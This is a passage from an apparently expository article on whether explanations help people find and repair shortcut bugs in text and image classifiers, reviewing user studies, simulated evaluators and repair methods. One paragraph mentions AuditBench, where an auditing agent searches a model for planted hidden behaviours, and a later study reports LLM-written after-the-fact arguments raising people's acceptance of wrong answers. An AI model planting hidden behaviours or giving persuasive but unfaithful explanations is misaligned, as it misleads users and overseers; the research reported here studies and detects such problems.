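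The value of an explanation depends just as much on how bad each mistake is. If missing a bug is ten times as bad as investigating a sound classifier, the explanation of one affected text adds nothing, because the developer should investigate whether or not the classifier is flagged. An unflagged classifier still has an 11% chance of being buggy (0.05/0.45), so approving it has an expected loss of 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, against 0.89 for investigating it.

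People and software can also fail to use available information. Some AuditBench runs gave Sheshadri and colleagues' agent a tool for making the target model continue a passage, and in two-thirds of those runs the agent never used it. An automated version of the tool reliably revealed one group of planted behaviours, but the agent with the basic tool found them in only about 15% of runs.

### Training an algorithm in place of the participant

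The diagnosis calculation uses invented probabilities, and for real explanations nobody knows them. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, estimate how informative explanations are by training an algorithm, which they call an agent, to do the participant's task. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. Build many examples of exactly what a participant would see, and attach the correct answer to each.
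2. Train the agent to predict the answer from that information.
3. Measure its accuracy on new examples, and compare the results for different explanation methods.

No decision rule can beat the ideal reasoner, so apart from sampling error the agent's accuracy is a lower limit for R(V).

Chen and colleagues' debugging experiment used a classifier that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The planted bug replaces the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, imitating a common way of handling missing data. This can bias how the classifier treats that age. To create one example, they drew a sample of the records, inserted the bug with probability 0.5, trained a classifier, and collected its predictions and explanations for a number of people. The agent had to decide whether the classifier had been trained on corrupted data.

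They then gave the same task to 80 crowd workers, 20 for each type of information. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. The workers saw explanations for 1,000 people at a time, combined into scatter plots. In the table, a GAM is a simple model that adds up one contribution per feature, and these contributions serve as its explanation.

| Information shown | Agent, 1 person | Agent, 10 people | Agent, 100 people | Agent, 1,000 people | Crowd workers, 1,000 people |
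|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The agent and the workers both did better with SHAP and GAM than with LIME or predictions alone. For the workers, all four differences were statistically significant. The agent's results also show that the scatter plots were necessary, because a single explanation reveals little about this bug.

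This agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because a random guess at the best two of four types of information would be right one time in six. The workers who saw only predictions did worse than a coin toss, so comparing against them makes explanations look more helpful than they were. SHAP's advantage was 27 points over that group but only 17 over guessing.

A second task, in which a different method was best, gives stronger support. Workers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, and had to decide whether the pricing model would raise the price if the item were longer. Workers answered correctly 69.4% of the time with LIME and 41.4% with SHAP, while the agent scored 99.7% with LIME and 64.9% with SHAP. A researcher who picked one method for both tasks based on its general reputation would have chosen the wrong one for one of them.

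Simulation also makes it easy to vary the bug, whereas a study with people would need new participants for every setting. When the corruption affected only 5% of the data, the agent's accuracy was still 81% with SHAP but only 59% with GAM.

### What a simulated user leaves open

The agent's 100% accuracy doesn't predict human accuracy, since the workers reached only 67.4%. People can misread explanations in ways that an algorithm doesn't. In a pilot of the furniture task, Chen and colleagues told workers that a positive score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many workers concluded that increasing the measurement would raise the price further, which doesn't follow. The researchers wrote less about the scores in the final instructions so that workers would learn from the feedback instead.

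A low score for the agent is also hard to interpret, because it may result from the agent's own design. This limits the screening that Chen, Plumb and colleagues propose in *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, an earlier version of the work. They argue that an explanation must be predictive to be useful, so researchers can screen out those with which the agent fails. The agent in the table adds up its representations of the individual explanations. When Chen and colleagues joined the representations end to end instead, accuracy with SHAP explanations for 100 people fell from 99.8% to 57.9%, even though the explanations contained the same information. The new agent needed 4.5 times as much training data to catch up.

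High scores can also mislead, because the agent doesn't check whether an explanation is faithful. A method could encode the answer in its choice of highlights, as L2X's selector did with digits, and give the agent perfect accuracy. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately.

The most serious limitation for debugging is probably that the agent learns from up to 1,000 labelled examples of classifiers with and without one particular bug. Trained on the "movie" bug, it would learn to check the score of "movie", and its accuracy would show that the explanations contain the clue. But a developer has no such examples and doesn't know which word to check. The experiments also leave out spurious correlations, the kind of bug that matters most here. Chen and colleagues wanted to simulate one from an image study by Adebayo and colleagues, but couldn't recreate it because the code was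 unavailable. They instead simulated the study's bug of mislabelled training data, where the agent's accuracy exceeded 95% with the model's predictions but was only 50% to 65% with highlighted images.

A pre-trained language model can take the participant's place without being trained on labelled examples of the bug. *ConSim* (2025) uses such models to evaluate explanations based on concepts rather than words, as an approximate test that could justify a later study with people. The models' individual answers can differ a good deal from people's. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a language model and human participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, and their yes-or-no predictions matched only about 60% of the time.

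A model standing in for human participants could get many individual answers wrong and still rank explanation methods correctly, and researchers need that ranking to decide which methods to test. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared rankings from 14 models that accept both text and images with the human results of five user studies. Agreement varied with the model and the task, so a researcher would need human results from a similar task before relying on a model's rankings for a new task.

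## Testing whether people find the bug

The first experiments with people were encouraging. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports two on finding faults, one with text and one with images.

### Early successes

In the text experiment, crowd workers picked which of the two newsgroup classifiers they expected to do better in the real world. One of the classifiers relied on words such as "Posting". The workers had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They chose after seeing six posts, each with up to six important words per classifier. The words appeared as bar charts beside the text and the prediction, according to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019).

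Ribeiro and colleagues repeated this with 100 people in each of four groups. The groups differed in how software picked the posts and in the scoring method, which was either LIME or a simpler procedure that removes the most influential words one by one. All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier, and the group with LIME and submodular pick did best.

No group worked without explanations. That matters less here than usual, because someone who sees only posts and predictions has little basis for choosing and would probably be right about half the time. The bigger limitation is that participants can tell from the question that one classifier is worse than the other, a hint that a developer with a single classifier doesn't have.

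For the image experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten new photographs with the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions again.

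| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights probably caused most of this change, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure how much. Every student also looked at the photographs and answered a second time, and either could have helped without any highlights. Twelve students had thought of the background before seeing the highlights, perhaps because the ten photographs included the two mistakes that best reveal the rule. Someone who doesn't know about the snow couldn't choose such a set on purpose. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so a student who always blames the background would have counted as a success.

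Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text with nine graduate students who had experience with such models. They planted neutral adjectives, common first names or gendered pronouns in IMDB training reviews so that these words indicated the sentiment. In the test reviews, the planted words had no connection to sentiment. The students had to name the planted words. Each student used three kinds of explanation, saw ten misclassified reviews for each, and could type new texts into the classifier.

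| Explanation | Success in naming planted words | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients on the review itself | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with their important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students knew they were looking for specific words tied to sentiment, and they saw only reviews the classifier had got wrong. With word scores, they still found the right answer less than a third of the time. With nine people, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. The 3.7% result is more convincing, because most students gave up early when they had to work out for themselves why a long training review mattered. Again, there was no group without explanations, so nobody knows how many planted words the students would have found by trying out texts alone.

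### When nobody names the fault in advance

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

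To verify the shortcut, the researchers took images that the model had not assigned to that class, added the planted signal, and counted how many the model then assigned to it. They considered a model faulty if more than 85% of the images switched to the class, and sound if fewer than 10% did, whichever class or signal they tested.

They then compared heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution score. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the plain gradient on dog photographs with the tag.

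| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model, tagged image | A heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.71 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, ordinary image | Sound model, same image | 0.42 |
| False alarm | Sound model, tagged image | Faulty model, same image | 0.59 |
| False alarm, second version | Sound model, tagged image | A heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.76 |

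A good method would score high on the first measure and low on the others. In the last result, which is the worst, the sound model's heatmap resembled the tag-only heatmap slightly more than the faulty model's did, even though the sound model ignores the tag. For the other three methods on the dog photographs, the faulty model's heatmap was closer, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. Someone who saw the tag light up could therefore conclude very little. On the hand X-rays the gap was wider, at 0.09 to 0.21. With the blurred background, the known-signal score never exceeded 0.35, so the methods mostly missed that shortcut even when the researchers knew where to look.

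The evidence from images without the tag is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of these images give no warning. But three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 on the cause-for-concern measure, roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. The difference may still be useless in practice, because a developer has only one of the two models and can't compare them.

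For the study with people, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The study covered three kinds of explanation:

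- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.
- Concept activation, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user has defined with example images, such as "has a hospital tag".
- A ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

In the control condition, participants saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

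| Information shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective when participants didn't know about the shortcut, because no group clearly rejected the faulty model. This is fair, but the explanations did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. Influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so they seem only to have made people more cautious. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, the sound model's rating stayed at 4. A developer who feels unsure might investigate further, but the study didn't measure whether that would lead them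 to the shortcut.

Among the participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those given concept activation rejected the faulty model, and Adebayo and colleagues limit this result to visible signals. Concept activation tests a concept that the user names, so it suits someone who already suspects the right one but can't suggest what to suspect.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a similar result from an earlier study of 54 people. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, one of which relied on image backgrounds. With gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds, but with integrated gradients it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the highlights weren't where they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants firmly rejected a model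 trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these explanations often contain information about the shortcut, but in a form that people can't perceive. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a test with artificial heatmaps, a perfect explanation scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and pure noise scored 0.965, so a high score may mean little. The scores for heatmaps, concepts and training examples also have different units, so the three can't be compared.

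Their alternative replaces the person with a trained classifier, much as SimEvals does:

1. Train 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model each explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the explainer's score, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

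The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square, a stripe or noise. On one dataset, heatmaps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential training examples scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On the other, heatmaps scored at least 0.987. The classifier could recognise faulty models even from images of an unrelated class with no planted signal, where a person would notice nothing in the heatmaps.

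This doesn't contradict the study with people, because Adebayo and colleagues measured what people did with the explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues measured what information the explanations contained. However, the classifier learned from 140 models, half of which had the same shortcut it later had to detect. A developer who could build that training set would already know what to look for, so the word "unknown" in the reply's title is too strong.

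Some of these findings should apply to text. A review without the word "movie" is like an X-ray without the tag. False alarms are also likely, since a method may highlight an unusual word whether or not the classifier uses it. But a suspicion is easier to check in text, because replacing a word takes less work than removing blur from an X-ray. The equivalent of blur in text is probably something like writing style or sentence length, which is hard to show by highlighting words.

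Explanations work better for checking a suspicion than for forming one, so developers also need a source of suspicions. Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model for this. They give it small batches of training texts without the labels, and it proposes surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. It also writes a line of code for each pattern to test whether a text contains that pattern. Most of the suggestions may be harmless, but they give the developer a list to check.

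### Editing hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most informative studies on text. Its classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that people were paid to write. The BERT classifier was right 89.8% of the time. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had few strong opinions about which words ought to matter.

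Each of the 173 crowd workers handled 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. For each review, the worker did two things:

1. Guess whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake.
2. Edit it for up to three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, without changing what the review conveyed about the stay. The new prediction and confidence appeared within seconds.

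People saw highlights only during training, after they had guessed. The test therefore measured what they had learned, because the explanation couldn't give them the answer. Each of the seven groups had about 25 people, and two groups worked with a simple linear classifier and five with BERT.

One BERT group saw highlights from LIME, and another saw highlights from integrated gradients. Two others saw highlights from a student model, a linear model that gives each word one fixed weight. Arora and colleagues trained it to reproduce BERT's labels on 13,700 additional reviews, and its labels matched BERT's on 88.2% of them. One of the two student-model groups also saw the 20 words with the largest weights for "genuine" and the 20 with the largest weights for "fake". The table gives the BERT results. Accuracy at guessing the label is measured over all 30 reviews, and the other columns cover only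 the test reviews.

| Shown during training | Labels guessed correctly | Labels flipped by editing | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the student | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Highlights from the student and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

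No explanation significantly improved people's guesses about the label. LIME and integrated gradients didn't improve their test edits either, but the word lists did. After adjusting for differences between the sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate that the group with lists flipped 18.7 percentage points more labels than the control group (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). For the student's highlights alone, they estimate a gain of 7.3 points (−0.8 to 15.4), which suggests that the highlights may help, but the interval includes zero.

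Participants did pay attention to the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of first word substitutions were on the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with the 20% expected from random editing. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student, so LIME did not make participants more successful.

People learned little about the linear classifier, even though its highlights showed its true word weights. During training, the highlights raised the share of flipped labels from 8% to 37%. In the test, without highlights, the share was 16%, compared with 15% for the control group. The paper's text calls the extra drop in confidence in the test significant at the 5% level, but the interval in its table, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero.

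### Why a word list might work better

To learn from highlights that "movie" matters, a person must notice it in one review, remember it, and recognise it several reviews later. A list combines the information from many reviews, so the person doesn't have to. It also contains words that aren't in the current review, so it can suggest what to add as well as what to delete. In the group with lists, about 18% of insertions in the test used one of the 40 listed words, although the lists were no longer on the screen.

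People also misread highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that the length of a word and of its sentence affects how important readers think the word is, even when the colours show its importance directly. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length with SHAP scores on Wikipedia texts, and found that capitalisation and a text's position in the series also affect readers' judgements. A list avoids some of these problems because the words are already selected and readers don't have to compare shades of colour.

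Participants could have succeeded by memorising a few words from the lists, without understanding the classifier any better. The task was to push BERT towards the other label, and the lists contained words that do this. Participants were no better than the control group at guessing BERT's labels, which fits this explanation. It would be useful to add a group whose lists were taken directly from the labelled reviews, without using BERT. If that group did equally well, the original lists would mostly be describing the dataset.

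For debugging, though, the student may only need to memorise the right word. If 3.3% of 13,700 reviews contained a shortcut word, the student would have about 450 examples to learn its weight from, and a developer could find the word without reading any of those reviews. The word would still have to rank in the top 20, ahead of ordinary words of praise. A linear student also can't represent a word whose effect depends on context. MOXIE's student can, but nobody has tested whether it helps people find bugs.

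Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used hotel reviews from the same collection to study a different question, whether a classifier can help people recognise fake reviews. Each group had 80 crowd workers. Highlights alone helped slightly, while showing the predicted label raised accuracy by about 21% relative to no help. This measures how much people gain from following a classifier that is right 87% of the time. If the classifier relied on a shortcut that failed on new reviews, the people who followed it most closely would make the most mistakes.

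### Feeling helped

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing whether it did, but what they say can be very misleading. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) shows this in a study that gave people difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged whether eight answers were correct.

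| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not asked | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 60.4% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.0% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 56.5% | 60.4% | 54.0% |

People rated how well the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument got the highest rating, although a different model had written it afterwards, so it couldn't show how the first model had reached its answer. The full reasoning got the lowest rating, but the people who saw it judged slightly more accurately. With about 200 judgements per group, differences of a few points in accuracy could be chance, so the study doesn't establish which explanation is best. But it gives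 good reason not to use ratings as a substitute for accuracy.

The relationship between helpfulness ratings and accuracy also differed between groups. When people rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. People shown arguments for and against were right more often after a "helpful" rating (64.0%) than after an "unhelpful" one (50.9%).

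Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. This contradicts their claim that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%.

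These were answers to exam questions, not the decisions of a text classifier, so the numbers don't transfer to word scores. But *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar mismatch with a simpler system. Participants decided whether the food on a plate exceeded a certain fat content, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. They noticed its mistakes more often when it showed similar plates, but they preferred and trusted it more when it listed the ingredients it had recognised. When other participants only had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred the similar plates. A researcher who relied on preferences would therefore have chosen the ingredient list for the decision task, the one that mattered, even though the similar plates helped people notice more mistakes.

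### A design for a sound study

Adebayo and colleagues come closest to a good test of debugging, with a hidden fault, a control condition and a sound model. But they used images and asked for a recommendation instead of asking people to find the fault. A study of text classifiers could combine their design with the editing task from Arora and colleagues:

1. Plant several different shortcuts, each in its own classifier, and verify that each classifier uses its shortcut. Train an equal number of sound classifiers with similar test accuracy.
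2. Tell participants that half of the classifiers have a fault, but not what kind. State the reward for finding one and the penalty for a false alarm.
3. Randomly assign people to groups with no explanation, highlights on single texts, or a global word list. Give all of them the same time, the same predictions and the same freedom to try out texts.
4. Add a group with meaningless highlights. In an image study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people with uninformative heatmaps predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people with none, so highlights can do harm as well as attract attention.
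5. Draw the texts at random from a realistic collection, or let each group's software choose them without knowing the shortcut. Count the time spent reading as part of the cost.
6. Ask participants to name the faulty rule and write new texts on which it causes a mistake. Run the classifier on these texts, and again with the suspected word replaced. If "a dull, clumsy movie" comes out positive and "a dull, clumsy film" negative, the participant has found the bug.
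7. Collect ratings of trust and helpfulness, but report them separately.

The first step needs sound classifiers as well as faulty ones because explanations can make people suspicious of both. Suppose people who see highlights report a fault in 60% of faulty classifiers and 50% of sound ones, while the control group does so for 40% of faulty classifiers and 10% of sound ones. A study with only faulty classifiers would show a 20-point benefit from highlights. In a study with equal numbers of both kinds, people who see highlights would be right 55% of the time and the control group 65%.

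Researchers can also account for participants' confidence. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, asked people to pick the more reasonable of two classifiers that had given a text the same label. Correct choices scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, wrong choices scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if unsure, and no preference scored 0. This scoring penalises explanations that make people confidently wrong. They also included random highlights as a baseline.

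The order of the texts is probably a smaller concern. In an image-debugging experiment in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), accuracy was 75% or 76% whether the model's correct explanations came mainly early, mainly late or evenly spread. Difficulty mattered far more, with 88% accuracy on easy images and 62% on hard ones. Each group should therefore get texts of similar difficulty.

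Most of the studies so far also had too few participants for a test that records only whether each person found the bug. If 30% of people find the bug without explanations and 50% with them, researchers need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 people per group, they would have the same chance only if explanations raised the success rate from 30% to about 69%.

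## Turning an explanation into a repaired classifier

A developer who has shown that "a dull, clumsy movie" comes out positive and "a dull, clumsy film" negative knows what is wrong but still has to change the classifier. The main options differ in which part they change and in what they need from a person:

| Repair | What changes | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words or add texts | The training data | The words to delete, or new texts that break the shortcut |
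| Penalise reliance on marked words | The training objective | Words to ignore or to use |
| Disable internal features | Connections inside the trained classifier | A judgement on whether each feature is relevant |
| Retrain the last layer | The weights that turn a text's vector into label scores | Texts in which the shortcut does not predict the label |

The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of texts where the classifier does worst. For the "movie" bug, the four groups are positive and negative reviews, each with and without the word. If a classifier gets 10% of the negative reviews containing "movie" right and 95% of the reviews in each other group, its worst-group accuracy is 10%, however high its overall accuracy.

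### Changing the training texts

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) describes two earlier systems that repair a classifier by changing its training data. In the first, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, people looked at LIME explanations of single predictions and picked out irrelevant words. The software then deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier, and the process ran for three rounds. The second, CAIPI, uses the same kind of feedback to generate extra training texts. *FIND* argues that corrections to single predictions can together make the classifier worse, and that people can correct only errors related to the texts they see.

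Deleting a word also achieves little if other words carry the same information. For example, deleting "he" and "she" from biographies leaves the first names, and a classifier can infer gender from those.

The most direct repair for the "movie" bug is to add negative reviews containing the word, since their absence caused it. A developer who suspects "movie" can search for such reviews instead of labelling thousands at random.

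### Penalising reliance on marked words

Explanation regularisation keeps the texts and changes what the classifier minimises during training:

L = L_cls + λ · L_expl

Here L_cls is the ordinary loss for wrong labels, L_expl measures how far the attribution scores are from the scores a person wants, and λ sets the weight of L_expl. Suppose "movie" has a score of 0.6 in a positive review, the developer wants 0, and λ is 0.5. With absolute error, the word adds 0.3 to the loss. All the training reviews with "movie" are positive, so L_cls alone doesn't discourage the classifier from using the word as a shortcut. The L_expl penalty does, even without negative reviews that contain "movie". Rieger and colleagues planted their "text" and "video" decoys to test a penalty of this kind.

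*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive web tool built around this idea. It shows the word scores for one text, or a list of all words ranked by average score. The user clicks on a word to remove it, which sets its target score to 0, or to add it, which sets the target to 1. Removing a word from the list applies to every text that contains it, so the user would only have to remove "movie" once. The tool then retrains the classifier with the penalty.

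Lee and colleagues trained their classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and tested it on other reviews. On a separate collection of film reviews, its accuracy was 82.0% without the penalty and 94.0% or 94.5% with it, depending on how L_expl measured distance. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 94.4% with one distance measure and to 91.8% with the other. On Amazon reviews, one measure raised accuracy and the other lowered it slightly. The feedback in these experiments came from existing annotations, not from users. In the only test with people, two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text with the tool and 110 seconds when they marked the important words from scratch.

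Much of the largest gain probably comes from a baseline that was low by chance. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained the same kind of model on the same sentences 15 times. Without any penalty, its F1 score on the same film reviews averaged 91.0, with a standard deviation of 4.4 between runs. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and for a task like this it should be close to accuracy. The baseline of 82.0 is therefore about two standard deviations below that average.

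Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether the penalty changes what the classifier relies on. They used it to push the scores towards words that people had labelled as carrying sentiment, then checked the result with scoring methods that the penalty had not used. The last column shows how well the sentiment words rank under one such method, DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network. Random scores would give a value of 50.

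| Training | Film reviews, F1 | Yelp, F1 | IMDB, F1 | Sentiment words under DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 58.4 |
| Strict limit on attention across all layers | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 76.9 |

The penalty on top-layer attention improved the attention scores' ranking of sentiment words from 35.6 to 78.6, as intended, but DecompX showed no change. The classifier had learned to produce attention that looked right in its last layer while still using other words in the layers below. The small gains on new datasets therefore can't come from greater reliance on sentiment words, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the penalty mainly makes badly generalising runs less common. Only the strict version made the classifier rely more on the marked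 words, and it did worse on every new dataset.

This experiment marked all the sentiment words in each text, but a developer with the "movie" bug would penalise only one word, which may work better. In either case, once training has targeted a set of scores, the developer can no longer use those scores to check whether the repair worked. The developer has to replace "movie" in many reviews and see whether the label changes. MOXIE's bias queries could speed up this check.

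### Switching off what a network has learned

In FIND, people judge the classifier's internal features, which makes the method less dependent on any one text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used convolutional networks with 30 features. Each feature detects certain phrases of two, three or four words and outputs the strength of the best match in the text. The software collects the training phrases that triggered a feature and displays them as a word cloud, with stronger matches in larger type. One cloud for sentiment contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

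Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the label it fitted, or neither. If the majority answer differed from the label that the feature supports in the network, FIND disabled the feature. The original network computes its label probabilities from the feature values f, weights W and constants b. FIND adds a matrix Q:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Q starts with every entry equal to 1, and disabling feature i sets column i to 0. The software then retrains the last layer on the original data while the rest of the network stays fixed.

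A first experiment, using networks trained on only 500 Yelp reviews, tested whether people can judge features in this way. The workers could evidently tell which features were useful, since disabling the ten they rated highest lowered F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten they rated lowest raised it to 0.743.

The repair experiments used four datasets, with three networks for each. Each gender gap in the table is the absolute difference between the error rate for texts about men and the overall error rate, plus the corresponding difference for texts about women, so 0 is ideal.

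| Task | Features disabled, of 30 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | Gender gap, false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| | | Gender gap, false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Tweets: abusive or not | 12 | Gender gap, false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 |
| | | Gender gap, false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Newsgroup posts: Christianity or atheism | 14.3 | F1 on religious web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
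| Amazon clothing reviews: sentiment | 6 | F1 on music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The newsgroup result is the best evidence that FIND can repair a bug that nobody has identified in advance. Many of the word clouds for atheism were full of people's names, such as "Keith" and "Gregg", and workers only had to notice that these didn't fit the label. F1 on the original newsgroup data fell from 0.853 to 0.828, as expected when a classifier stops using a shortcut that worked on that data. For the biographies, by contrast, workers were told not to treat gender words as evidence for either occupation, so they already knew about the bug.

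On the abusive tweets, the repair made the bias worse. Several features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers kept them because the abuse was relevant. Disabling 12 other features probably gave these more influence. One annotator then disabled every feature whose word cloud contained a gender word, which was 18 of the 30. The gaps fell to 0.205 and 0.184, but F1 also fell, from 0.783 to 0.743.

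Mixed features like these are a general problem for FIND, because a person can only keep or disable a whole feature. Large numbers of features are also a problem, and BERT has 768 before its last layer. The method also did poorly on a bidirectional LSTM, where disabling the middle-rated features hurt accuracy more than disabling the highest-rated ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds didn't describe that network's features properly.

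### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites a vector x from inside a language model as a sum of learned directions:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + error

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active. Training pushes most of these activations to zero for any given text, in the hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features in a repair method called SHIFT:

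1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. The estimate is a version of integrated gradients, applied to features instead of words.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

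The test used biographies of professors and nurses and a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels therefore did not distinguish profession from gender, and the classifier mostly learned gender. On a balanced test set, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9%. Its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%.

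The first step left 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. Setting all 55 to zero raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. Further training on the same one-sided biographies raised it to 89.0%, and the output then matched gender only 52.0% of the time, close to chance.

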